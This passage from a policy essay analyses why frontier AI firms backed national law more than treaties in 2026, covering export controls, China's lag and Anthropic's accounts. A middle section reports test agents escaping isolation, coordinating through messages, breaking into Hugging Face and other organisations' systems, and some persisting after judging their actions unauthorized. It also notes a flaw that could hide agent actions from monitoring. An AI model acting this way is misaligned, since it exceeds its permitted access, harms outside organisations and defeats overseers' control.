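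In March 2023, Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and he founded xAI the same year. His record shows how poorly a person's support for a general slowdown can predict what their own company does.

Meta has shown the least interest in outside rules. In July 2025 it refused to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document that companies can use to show they comply with EU law. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Wang's November appeal to AI researchers does not fit any of the four kinds of support.

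### The Chinese developers

Chinese developers have made voluntary commitments too. Zhipu made one in Seoul, and in December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, signed safety commitments through an industry association. They promised to test their models for dangers and to be open about their safety practices.

The Chinese government has been more active internationally than the country's AI firms, and in July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Chinese firms rarely campaign in public for a foreign policy that their government has not adopted, so the lack of a Chinese equivalent to Amodei's essays is weak evidence of what their executives think. If those executives come to support a treaty, the first public sign may well be a government proposal.

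The official Chinese press was hostile to Amodei's plan. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the Global Times, a state-run newspaper, which accused him of trying to hold back China's AI and exclude China from global AI governance. The accusation has some basis, given the coalition he proposed in June and his support for export controls. American firms may find it hard to win Chinese support for a common limit while they lobby to cut off China's supply of chips.

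### The charge of self-interest

Critics of Anthropic point to its commercial position. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but objects to giving the head of the company that is currently winning so much influence over the pace of AI development. This objection applies even if Amodei is sincere, because a sincere leader can also overlook how much a rule favors his own company.

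Other critics think the warnings serve to attract investors. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) interprets a June report from Anthropic as a call to slow or pause frontier research, and notes that the company had reportedly filed to go public days earlier. Anthropic went public in November. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) puts its valuation at about $1.5 trillion and alleges that the outside evaluators Amodei favors would come from organizations with funding or personal ties to Anthropic. If so, requiring companies to hire these evaluators could give Anthropic indirect influence over its competitors. The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam, quoted by Freedom Bunker, worries about the officials who would have the power to stop a model, and expects the largest companies to write rules that keep others out.

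Amodei acknowledges that his support for regulation has brought accusations of hype and regulatory capture, and says that Anthropic has tried to put prudence before profit. His best evidence is the six-week training delay, which is long when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares rose by about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement, but this is weak evidence that the delay did not hurt Anthropic financially. The stock was recovering from a fall the week before, and Reuters reported the same day that Anthropic was about to make an announcement about encryption.

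OpenAI's wish to exempt startups, which Lehane repeats, answers Le Pogam's complaint better than Karpf's objection.

The critics' account explains the firms' requests at least as well as the firms' own account does. National law and tighter export controls would help protect a leading American firm from foreign competition. If the firms mainly feared that someone, anywhere in the world, would lose control of an AI system, an agreement that also bound Chinese developers should be among their main requests. Amodei replies that the United States could not yet verify such an agreement and would need a larger lead to negotiate it. His position is coherent, but a company that simply wanted to stay ahead could give the same reasons.

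### Positions in December 2026

| Firm | Recent text or endorsement | Date | Kind of support |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Altman and Brockman's essay on limits | November 30, 2026 | Voluntary commitments shared by developers; in earlier texts, binding national law and non-binding international coordination |
| Anthropic | Amodei's second essay on pacing | November 30, 2026 | Binding national law; non-binding international coordination |
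| Google | Hassabis's endorsement of pacing | September 2026 | Unclear beyond voluntary commitments |
| Microsoft | Nadella's endorsement of pacing | September 2026 | Unclear beyond voluntary commitments |
| xAI | Musk's endorsement of pacing | September 2026 | Unclear beyond voluntary commitments |
| Meta | Wang's essay on loss of control | November 22, 2026 | None of the four |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu | Chinese industry safety commitments | December 2024 | Voluntary commitments |

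## What the incidents of 2026 did to company positions

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. By mid-September, OpenAI had asked Congress for mandatory rules, and Amodei had called on the whole industry to slow down. The break-in preceded these calls but may not have caused them. Anthropic had already asked for binding law in June, and new models, an election and a share listing all came in the same half-year.

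### The break-ins

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran them without the safeguards it applies to its public products, in environments meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found a way online, left each other messages, and searched other companies' systems for answers to the test. From July 11 they ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained some private data, but none of this improved their scores.

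Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed earlier signs. An agent left the first unauthorized message on May 12, 60 days before the break-in. One team at OpenAI noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not realize what was happening. OpenAI estimates that its newer monitoring system would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face.

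Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and announced it on July 16. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system, but the company did not yet know who was running it. OpenAI made the connection on July 20 and disclosed it the next day.

That disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. It began the review on July 23 and suspended all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. By July 24 it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations. It notified the organizations on July 27 and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on July 30. Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations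 Deploying AI Agents* reports that six of 141,006 runs were affected.

Claude mistook the real systems for part of the exercise, whereas some of OpenAI's agents wrote that their actions were probably unauthorized and continued anyway. Other OpenAI agents refused to take part.

Meta and Google disclosed breaches too. Common Dreams (2026) lists models from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic among those that broke their developers' safeguards. Amodei wrote that less severe incidents had happened across the industry and that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it.

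### What the companies did next

The table counts days from July 21, when OpenAI disclosed its role.

| Date | Days | Company | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 23 | 2 | Anthropic | Suspends its cybersecurity evaluations |
| August 18 | 28 | OpenAI | Announces a two-week pause in some training |
| September 9 | 50 | OpenAI | Asks for mandatory national regulation |
| September 12 | 53 | Anthropic | Calls for pacing and promises to admit outside evaluators |
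| September 20 | 61 | OpenAI | Pauses training again after another escape |
| September 28 | 69 | OpenAI | News reports say it has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra |
| November 30 | 132 | Both | Publish proposals for limits on frontier AI |

In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) attributes these steps both to the break-in and to early evidence that OpenAI's unreleased Astra model might reach "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk on the company's own scale. OpenAI reached that conclusion about Astra on August 7, 17 days after it disclosed the break-in.

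In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models because a research model had used a configuration error to get limited internet access. It then had teams of agents try to escape from its test environments, and fixed the flaws they found. Training resumed on October 1, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

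OpenAI announced on October 23 that it had resumed training (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). It had resumed 22 days earlier, so a competitor that had paused in response could have spent that time waiting while OpenAI trained. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, reported further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

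Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized limits in internal tests. By the end of November, reviewers were writing about GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI had skipped one release but continued to bring out more capable models.

### Whether the incidents changed what the companies asked for

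Amodei made Anthropic's request for mandatory testing in June, so the July disclosures cannot explain it. He cited the abilities of Mythos and a public backlash against unregulated AI, and he thought the backlash had made policymakers unusually willing to act.

Amodei first called for a slowdown in September and gave two reasons. He said that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and that OpenAI's agents had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective" in the break-in. He admitted that nobody had been hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. The break-in was also convenient evidence for him because it embarrassed a competitor, although he pointed to Anthropic's breaches as well.

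OpenAI changed its position more. In 2025 it wanted a voluntary federal partnership and an exemption from state laws. Its first response to the incident, in July, was technical. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role and promised tighter controls on its research systems and help for Hugging Face. In its longer account on August 26, it added that the whole industry would need to pay attention. It did not ask for a law in either text, and Lehane's request came two weeks after the second. He attributed the request to a recent jump in AI capabilities, which could equally refer to Astra or the break-in.

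Having an incident was not enough to make a company ask for binding law. Meta and Google both had incidents, but Meta did not change its position, and Google endorsed pacing only in general terms while it continued to release models. Severity may matter, since OpenAI had the worst incident and changed its position the most. However, OpenAI and Anthropic also had the most capable models, and both were preparing to sell shares to the public. With so few companies, it is impossible to separate the effects of a severe incident, a technical lead and a coming share sale.

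Skeptics' favorite explanation is the share sale. Anthropic listed on November 19 and raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Eleven days later, Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic had already listed a delay of "more than a month" among the risks in its October 26 prospectus. The blog complains that the company turned a warning to investors into a display of leadership, while it released new products on schedule ten days before the listing.

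The prospectus also supports Anthropic's case. The company had decided on the delay before the listing and the election, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so the delay was probably real. But the delay is weak evidence about the effect of incidents, because Amodei says no incident prompted it.

A wish to please investors explains OpenAI's position less well. The company said in September that it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). If safety was the true reason, that was a costly choice, but OpenAI may also have expected a stock offering to be poorly received so soon after the break-in.

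The election explains Amodei's second essay in November better than it explains OpenAI's call for national law in September. The Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) notes that the essay came out as Anthropic was preparing for Democrats to take control of Congress in January 2027. OpenAI made its call almost two months before the vote, although it could have anticipated the result from polls.

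Shortly before Amodei's first essay, Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned with a warning about the danger to humanity. Alberto thinks the resignation brought safety worries into the mainstream and the hacks made them concrete. He adds that the two leading American companies had little to fear from a slowdown then, because China was too far behind.

The incidents may have influenced company positions mainly through politicians' responses. In September, after the breaches, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules were in place. In the decision rule, such a bill raises the probability of a national law and lowers the company's value under that law. This gives a firm good reason to propose a milder bill, much as DuPont preferred a weak treaty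 to strict American rules.

The incidents clearly caused OpenAI's September pause and were one cause of its August pause. They probably hastened the company's request for national law, and they contributed to Amodei's call for pacing.

### More support for national law than for a treaty

Between July 21 and the end of November, no frontier AI firm publicly asked for binding international rules that would apply to itself. OpenAI's proposal for an international forum predated the break-in. Support grew for voluntary commitments and for binding national law.

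Amodei's September essay came closest to proposing a treaty. ABC News reports that he compared a speed limit on self-improving AI with Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each country its deterrent. He argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up relatively little strategic advantage. He cited the break-in in the same essay, so it may have made him more willing to consider such a limit. But he ranked the limit among the hardest parts of his plan.

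Even the support for national law may be weaker than it looks. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI, quoted by Common Dreams, says that Anthropic has supported only one federal bill. It was an industry draft from October that would have displaced some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if it posed imminent catastrophic harm. That is much less than Amodei had asked for in June. Bullock expects the company to keep opposing strong bills, and suggests testing this by writing the bill that Amodei's November essay describes and seeing whether Anthropic backs it. If Bullock is right about the October draft, the incidents changed the company's essays more than its lobbying.

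Another reason the incidents did not lead to calls for a treaty is that OpenAI could stop its own agents from escaping by isolating them better, whatever a Chinese laboratory did. A chemical company could not have protected the ozone layer by acting alone, because CFCs from every country ended up in the same atmosphere.

### Compared with the ozone hole

The ozone hole was a shared harm that any government with the right instruments could measure. It returned each spring, so scientists could see whether it was growing. It also threatened people with skin cancer, whether or not they had used spray cans.

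The evidence on AI incidents is mostly in company logs. METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page study of the Hugging Face break-in, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the first messages in May. It also excludes most of the following week, when the agents took over one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

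There is also no reliable count of incidents that could show a trend. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity by its agents since July, but it found these cases by searching past activity. A rising count could mean worse behavior or better searching, and companies that never search will report no incidents.

The AI evidence was better in one respect, because the agents had written down much of their reasoning. OpenAI could therefore publish an explanation about six weeks after the break-in, whereas scientists needed more than two years to tie the ozone hole firmly to chlorine compounds. OpenAI also changed its position faster than DuPont, in 50 days rather than 16 months. But DuPont asked for an international limit after it had already lost sales to foreign producers under a purely American ban, which no frontier AI firm has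 experienced yet.

The American incidents did not persuade China either. Its foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call for pacing as "fearmongering". *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) attributes this partly to fierce opposition to American containment. Singer thinks Beijing may well change its position if Chinese companies start to see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. That could happen fairly soon, since OpenAI believes that open models will shortly be as capable as the ones that broke into Hugging Face, but a Chinese company might not disclose such an incident.

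### How warning shots change policy

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot". In writing on AI safety, the term usually means a failure that does limited harm but shows that something much worse could follow. Political scientists have studied a broader category called focusing events, which are sudden, harmful events that the public and policymakers learn of at about the same time. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997), which compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, finds that their effect depends heavily on whether organized groups are ready to use them.

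On this view, the incidents of 2026 favored national law partly because proposals the companies could support already existed. Anthropic had published a legislative proposal in June, and California had bills that OpenAI could endorse. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns about superintelligence, had also published a full draft treaty in November 2025. But the treaty was meant to halt the premature creation of superintelligence, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to slow development without halting it.

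A much worse accident can even work against a treaty. Congress had been deadlocked over oil spill liability for more than a decade when the Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989. The spill broke the deadlock, and Congress passed a strict national law the following year. The law let states impose tougher liability of their own, and the United States stayed out of the revised international conventions, which would have restricted the states' power to do so.

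Others doubt that warning shots change even the company involved. In a 2024 essay, Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, was not confident that catching an AI system trying to escape would persuade its developer to slow down or withdraw it. OpenAI did disable the unreleased model chiefly responsible for the break-in, and it paused training twice, which counts against his pessimism, though both pauses lasted two weeks or less.

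People can also draw opposite lessons from one incident. Hugging Face had investigated the attack with open-source models. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, said in a statement published by OpenAI that the incident proved the need for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". Someone who reasons this way may oppose a treaty that restricts the most capable models, because it could take tools away from defenders.

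### The case that a larger incident would bring secrecy

An AI system that can break into foreign computers is dangerous but also useful to a military. A serious incident could therefore persuade a government to take over the technology instead of limiting it by treaty. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the American government would eventually run frontier AI development in something like the Manhattan Project.

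Nuclear weapons are the obvious precedent. In June 1946, less than a year after Hiroshima, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy at the UN, but the plan failed. That August, the Atomic Energy Act gave the American government ownership of nuclear materials and the plants that made them, and imposed severe penalties for revealing secrets. Washington has already shown some willingness to restrict AI in this way. In June 2026, it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its newest models.

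Secrecy would make a treaty harder to reach. Other countries learned about the July break-in because two private companies published what they knew. If it had happened inside a classified program, foreign governments might never have learned of it, and the company's executives could not have campaigned for anything afterward.

The threat of a government takeover could still push a firm toward a treaty before any takeover happened. In the decision rule's starting example, a strict national rule leaves the firm worth 60, and the firm prefers a treaty if it thinks that rule is more than 50 percent likely. If the firm instead faced a takeover that left it worth 20, the threshold would fall to 25 percent. The threat has this effect only if the treaty would prevent the takeover.

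The Chernobyl accident of April 1986 is the best counterexample. The Soviet government kept quiet at first, but monitors in Sweden detected the radiation two days later. Within five months, governments had adopted two treaties, one on notifying other countries of nuclear accidents and one on helping affected countries respond. They did not adopt a treaty on reactor safety until 1994, and it left each country to regulate its own plants.

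A large AI incident would probably have effects more like Chernobyl's if it seriously damaged other countries and the victims could trace it to its source. If it mainly showed generals what the technology could do, the events of 1946 would be the better comparison.

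## Market data on leads, prices and margins

Incidents come without warning, but outsiders can follow a company's technical lead and profits from quarter to quarter. They had to guess at Anthropic's profit margins until late 2026, when the company published its accounts to sell shares. The margins were better than many observers had expected.

### How long a model stays on top

An American AI company's lead over its American rivals usually lasts weeks or months. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* cites 2025 data from Cursor, a programming tool that lets users choose among AI models, showing that the most popular model changed nearly every month. These data record programmers' choices, which depend on price and habit as well as a model's capability.

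The pattern seems to have continued in 2026. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September. About a month later, thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considered it clearly the best model available and expected it to remain so at least until OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI had released that model by the end of November, so Anthropic's clear lead may have lasted little more than two months.

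A company that falls behind can lose sales within a quarter. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 145 percent between the first and second quarters of 2026, but by only 47 percent between the second and third. thezvi links the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with its competitors'. Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026) reports that Meta and Microsoft, both huge customers, had begun pushing staff toward in-house tools. Daily use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, had meanwhile risen tenfold since early August.

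AI models also become outdated quickly. According to OnlyCFO's *Anthropic's S-1*, model versions less than six months old brought in over 80 percent of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Some of this is because customers switch to each new version. Even so, a company whose best model was six months behind would probably struggle to sell it at the same price.

### How far behind China is

Epoch AI, an American research organization, scores models on a single scale that combines many benchmarks, then counts the months between an American model reaching a score and a Chinese model matching it. By this method, Chinese models have trailed by about seven months on average, according to a December 2026 analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy.

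Epoch uses public release dates, which probably makes the American lead look too short. OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk adds two months to allow for this.

IFP instead estimates the lead from computing power. It estimates that the top American developers have about 16 times as much as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. It then subtracts about 6.5 months for distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one. The remaining gap of about 6.5 months is close to Epoch's, although ChinaTalk points out that the evidence on distillation is scarce.

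The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, estimated in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that open models lag closed ones by four to eight months. This is a rough guide to China's lag because many of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

| Estimate | Chinese lag | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | About 7 months | Public releases, on a combined scale |
| ChinaTalk | About 9 months | Epoch's figure plus 2 months for unreleased models |
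| IFP | About 6.5 months, or 13 without distillation | Difference in computing power |
| Amodei | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months | His own judgment |
| UK AI Security Institute | 4 to 8 months | Open models compared with closed ones, late 2025 |

Other evidence is roughly consistent with these figures. In April 2026, Kyle Chan told a House committee that China's top models lagged by several months or more. In June, Jie Tang, a co-founder of Zhipu, predicted that China would match Claude Mythos before the end of the year, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. METR tested an early version of Mythos in March, so if China matched it in December, the gap would be about nine months.

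The gap sounds smaller in Asia Society's report that Chinese models released around the Lunar New Year scored within a few percent of the leading American ones. Both descriptions can be true, because when the best models are already near the top score on a test, a few more points may take months of work.

The size of the lead also depends on which capability is measured. Bauschard asks which capabilities a country must lead in, by how much and for how long, to count as ahead. Chinese companies do better than American ones at generating video, according to Asia Society. In ChinaTalk's view, they are closest to the American frontier in programming by AI agents. That may matter more than video, since a model that programs well can help build its successor.

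### What slowing down would cost the leader

IFP's estimate implies that a company can give up a lot of computing power without losing much time. If 16 times the computing power is worth 13 months, each of the four doublings is worth a little over three months. American companies that gave up half their computing power would therefore lose about three months of their lead, assuming progress keeps depending on computing power as it has in the past.

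ChinaTalk argues that Chinese developers also depend heavily on following American ones, and calls this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind a leader. The term covers distillation, reading about methods that worked, stealing secrets, and buying training data a few months later at a much lower price. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without drafting.

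If this is right, a delay in American releases would slow China too. Suppose learning from American models saves Chinese developers six months, and American companies hold back each new model for an extra six months. The Chinese developers would lose about six months of new material to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. The earlier calculation, in which a 90-day wait used up a six-month lead after two generations, assumed that the delay would not slow Chinese progress.

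ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate without necessarily needing an agreement with China. This complicates the case for a treaty. Strict national law should make American firms want the same limits on their Chinese rivals, but less so if those rivals would slow down anyway.

American companies are also trying to stop distillation. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new protections have cut the data others harvest from its models by 90 to 99 percent. But Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the protections, and resellers in China already offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries. If the protections work, the American lead should grow, but China would depend less on American releases. American firms would therefore lose more of their lead if only the United States slowed down.

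### Who would want a freeze

A firm or country that is behind might want to freeze the race before it falls further back, or it might refuse because a freeze would keep it behind. A leader might want a freeze to preserve its position, or it might oppose one because it expects to pull further ahead.

Let g be how much the follower expects to gain on the leader if the race continues, and let c be what racing costs each of them in money and danger. A freeze keeps their positions as they are. The follower prefers it if c > g, and the leader prefers it if c > −g. With c set at 5, the results are:

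| Follower's expected gain, g | Does the follower want a freeze? | Does the leader? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | Yes |
| −10 | Yes | No |

So the side that expects to lose ground wants the freeze, whether or not it is ahead today. Both sides want one if they think the danger of the race outweighs any likely gain. But they may disagree about g, and if each is confident of gaining more than 5 on the other, neither will want a freeze.

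Amodei's view of China resembles the case in the last row. He expects export controls to widen the American lead over several years, so he has a reason to negotiate later. The Chinese government may expect to catch up, or may doubt that the United States would observe the same limits. According to Alberto, the Chinese government called Amodei's September plan a "Cold War playbook".

China would probably find a ceiling on AI capability easier to accept than a speed limit. If both countries accepted the same speed limit, China would stay behind, whereas Chinese developers could reach a fixed ceiling perhaps seven to nine months after the Americans. Amodei has suggested a speed limit, while Altman and Brockman want a ceiling that rises as safety improves.

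Anthropic's position relative to its competitors when Amodei first called for pacing in September is harder to judge. Karpf wrote that week that the company was beating OpenAI and had made a profit two quarters in a row, but the accounts it later published show an operating profit in only one quarter, from April to June. thezvi thought its models compared badly with the competition in the third quarter. A critic could therefore accuse Anthropic either of trying to lock in its lead or of asking for a pause because it was slipping.

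Amodei asked for stricter rules in November, after Opus 5.5 had restored Anthropic's position, which is some evidence against the idea that he wanted a pause because his company was behind. thezvi concludes from the prospectus that, apart from admitting outside evaluators, Anthropic will not limit its pace unless the rest of the industry does. The company told investors that its business would lose to rivals if it did not achieve recursive self-improvement, which is consistent with a fear of slowing down alone.

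### Export controls in place of a treaty

Under a treaty, the United States could slow down without being overtaken because China would slow down too. Export controls are meant to achieve the same result by slowing only China. Amodei would have democracies slow down only by as much as they lead, so anything that protects the lead gives them more room to slow down.

Besides chip controls, he has backed stronger protection against model theft and measures against unauthorized distillation, according to The Indian Express. Unlike a treaty, these measures don't need Beijing's consent or require the United States to check what Chinese companies do inside their data centers.

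Amodei argued for export controls before he became interested in pacing. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to the performance of American models at a lower cost, which some people took as proof that the controls had failed. Amodei replied in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that DeepSeek's success made them even more important. In May 2026, Anthropic argued that democracies held a substantial lead in computing power, which it called the most important ingredient of frontier AI. The next month, Amodei listed export controls among policies that keep options open until governments are ready to do more.

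The three bills he now supports are the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security acts, which thezvi also favors. Legislators are negotiating to add them to a defense bill that must pass before the end of 2026, according to The Business Times. American firms could therefore get tighter controls on their Chinese rivals within weeks, while a treaty would take years.

In the decision rule, controls make a strict national law more valuable to an American firm, because foreign rivals can take less advantage of the law. If D rises from 60 to 70 and the other values stay the same, the threshold for wanting a treaty rises from 50 to 67 percent. If D reaches 80, the firm gains nothing from a treaty.

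But controls may contribute less to the lead than Amodei suggests. Chan attributes China's shortage of computing power to limited capital as well as American policy. Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 alone. Chinese developers have also rented computing power abroad and obtained smuggled chips.

A more serious weakness is that chip controls cannot make a Chinese developer test its models or keep its agents isolated, so they leave the danger of a Chinese accident largely in place and may only delay it. The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade with countries outside the agreement, but it exempted those that met the same limits on CFCs. Chip controls would do more to bring China into a treaty if the United States made a similar offer.

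### What Anthropic's accounts show

Anthropic filed its prospectus on October 26 and updated it a week later. Its November listing raised $81.3 billion, less than the $100 billion that Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) had mentioned as possible. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* gives the figures up to June, and its *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) gives those for the third quarter.

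| Period | Revenue | Operating loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | $551 million |
| 2024 | $386 million | $2.98 billion |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | $8.06 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | $693 million |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | $567 million |

Headlines reported a much larger net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. Most of it was an accounting charge. Anthropic had borrowed money through notes that investors could exchange for shares, and those notes rose in value as the company did.

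Gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, is a better measure of how much competition has reduced prices. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that Anthropic's gross margin rose from 12 percent in the first half of 2025 to 85 percent a year later. After also subtracting marketing costs and the fees it pays to companies that resell its models, Anthropic kept 66 percent of its revenue. Those fees matter because almost half of its revenue came through the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

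These figures leave out the cost of developing models. A traditional software company can sell the same program for years, but Anthropic has to keep replacing its models to retain customers. OnlyCFO therefore moves half of the research budget into the cost of serving customers, which lowers the margin to about 55.5 percent. OnlyCFO admits that half is arbitrary, but some adjustment of this kind seems right.

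Before the filing, PitchBook (2026) estimated Anthropic's second-quarter gross margin at about 44 percent. Estimates for companies that have not published accounts may be just as far off.

Anthropic then returned to an operating loss, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Its adjusted operating margin, which excludes some costs such as share-based pay, fell from 19 to 15 percent, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). The company mainly blamed $5 billion of short-term computing power, which costs more than capacity under its long contracts, and $2 billion in non-cash charges for its donation program. So a shortage of chips seems to have hurt profits more than a price war did.

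OpenAI has filed confidentially for a listing but postponed it to 2027, so it has not published comparable accounts. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, cites an audited statement for 2025 that the writer Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. It shows revenue of $13.07 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion, or $1.60 for each dollar of revenue. Anthropic lost $1.76 per dollar that year. Without 2026 figures, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI's finances have improved as much as Anthropic's.

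### Whether models are becoming a commodity

The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen very quickly. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* tracked the price of the cheapest model that matched GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, on a standard test. It fell from $20 per million tokens (the small units of text that models process) in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. Epoch AI's *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025) found that prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the task and performance level.

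New models are getting cheaper to use as well. Anthropic says that a task costs about 40 percent less with Opus 5.5 than with Opus 5, and that typical work costs about 25 percent less with Fable 5.1 than with Fable 5. According to Tom's Hardware, the company attributes both reductions to lower prices and greater efficiency, and says that it preserved its margins.

Asia Society argues that models are rapidly becoming commodities. In April 2026, four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, were Chinese. Asia Society attributes this to their low cost and to demand for capable open models. In July, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that narrowed the American lead. ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* discusses whether open models would destroy the business for everyone.

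But the frequent changes of leader that Asia Society cites are weak evidence that AI models are a commodity. Customers who rush to each new model evidently think it is better than the last one. CFC buyers had no such reason to switch, because the same chemical from two producers did the same job. OpenRouter's ranking may also misrepresent the market, since its users can easily compare prices, while many large companies buy directly from the developer or through a cloud provider.

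Anthropic's margins are stronger evidence against commoditization. In a commodity market, competition should force a company to pass its savings on to customers, but Anthropic kept a much larger share of each dollar of revenue while its prices fell. Large customers are also becoming more closely tied to the company. More than half of those paying it at least $100,000 a year used both its developer platform and one of its applications in the third quarter, up from around 30 percent at the end of 2025, according to Financial Express.

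Fast revenue growth is weak evidence that a product is not a commodity, because commodity markets can grow too. Sales of CFCs grew through the mid-1980s even though prices were flat.

The most likely explanation is that older abilities have become a commodity and the newest have not. Chinese developers take about seven months to match an American model, and Anthropic earns over 80 percent of its revenue from versions less than six months old, so the company seems to make most of its money before a cheap equivalent exists. If open-weight models started to catch up in two or three months, frontier firms would have much less time to recover the cost of each new model.

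High margins might also come from scarcity, since sellers can charge high prices even for a commodity when supply is short, as oil producers do. Anthropic says that demand has consistently exceeded its computing power. More chips will arrive in 2027, and the company warns that its margins may shrink if the chips come before the revenue to pay for them. If margins fell after the shortage ended, that would be better evidence that AI is a commodity than any available now.

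Anthropic called for binding national law in 2026, just as it was earning its first operating profit. Thin margins therefore cannot explain what the firms asked for that year. A newly profitable company has more to lose from strict rules, so Anthropic's leaders either had other reasons or expected the rules to hurt their rivals more.

### What an AI firm could sell instead

DuPont could accept a limit on CFCs because it expected to sell its customers a more expensive replacement. The closest equivalent for an AI firm might be a model that a government has certified as safe, or one that only approved customers can use.

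Something like a market for restricted models already exists. ChinaTalk describes the White House's response to Mythos as a licensing system in practice. If a treaty required certification everywhere, businesses that now use a cheap uncertified model would have to buy a certified one. OpenAI and Anthropic would have a head start because they have already let in outside evaluators and limited access to their most dangerous capabilities. Customers pay little extra for a certificate today, but DuPont's substitutes for CFCs also had almost no buyers until governments limited CFCs.

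However, a certificate would be easier for competitors to obtain than DuPont's substitutes were to make. Google could certify its models too, and so could Alibaba if the treaty recognized Chinese testers. Unless the tests were very demanding, competition would soon lower the price of certified models.

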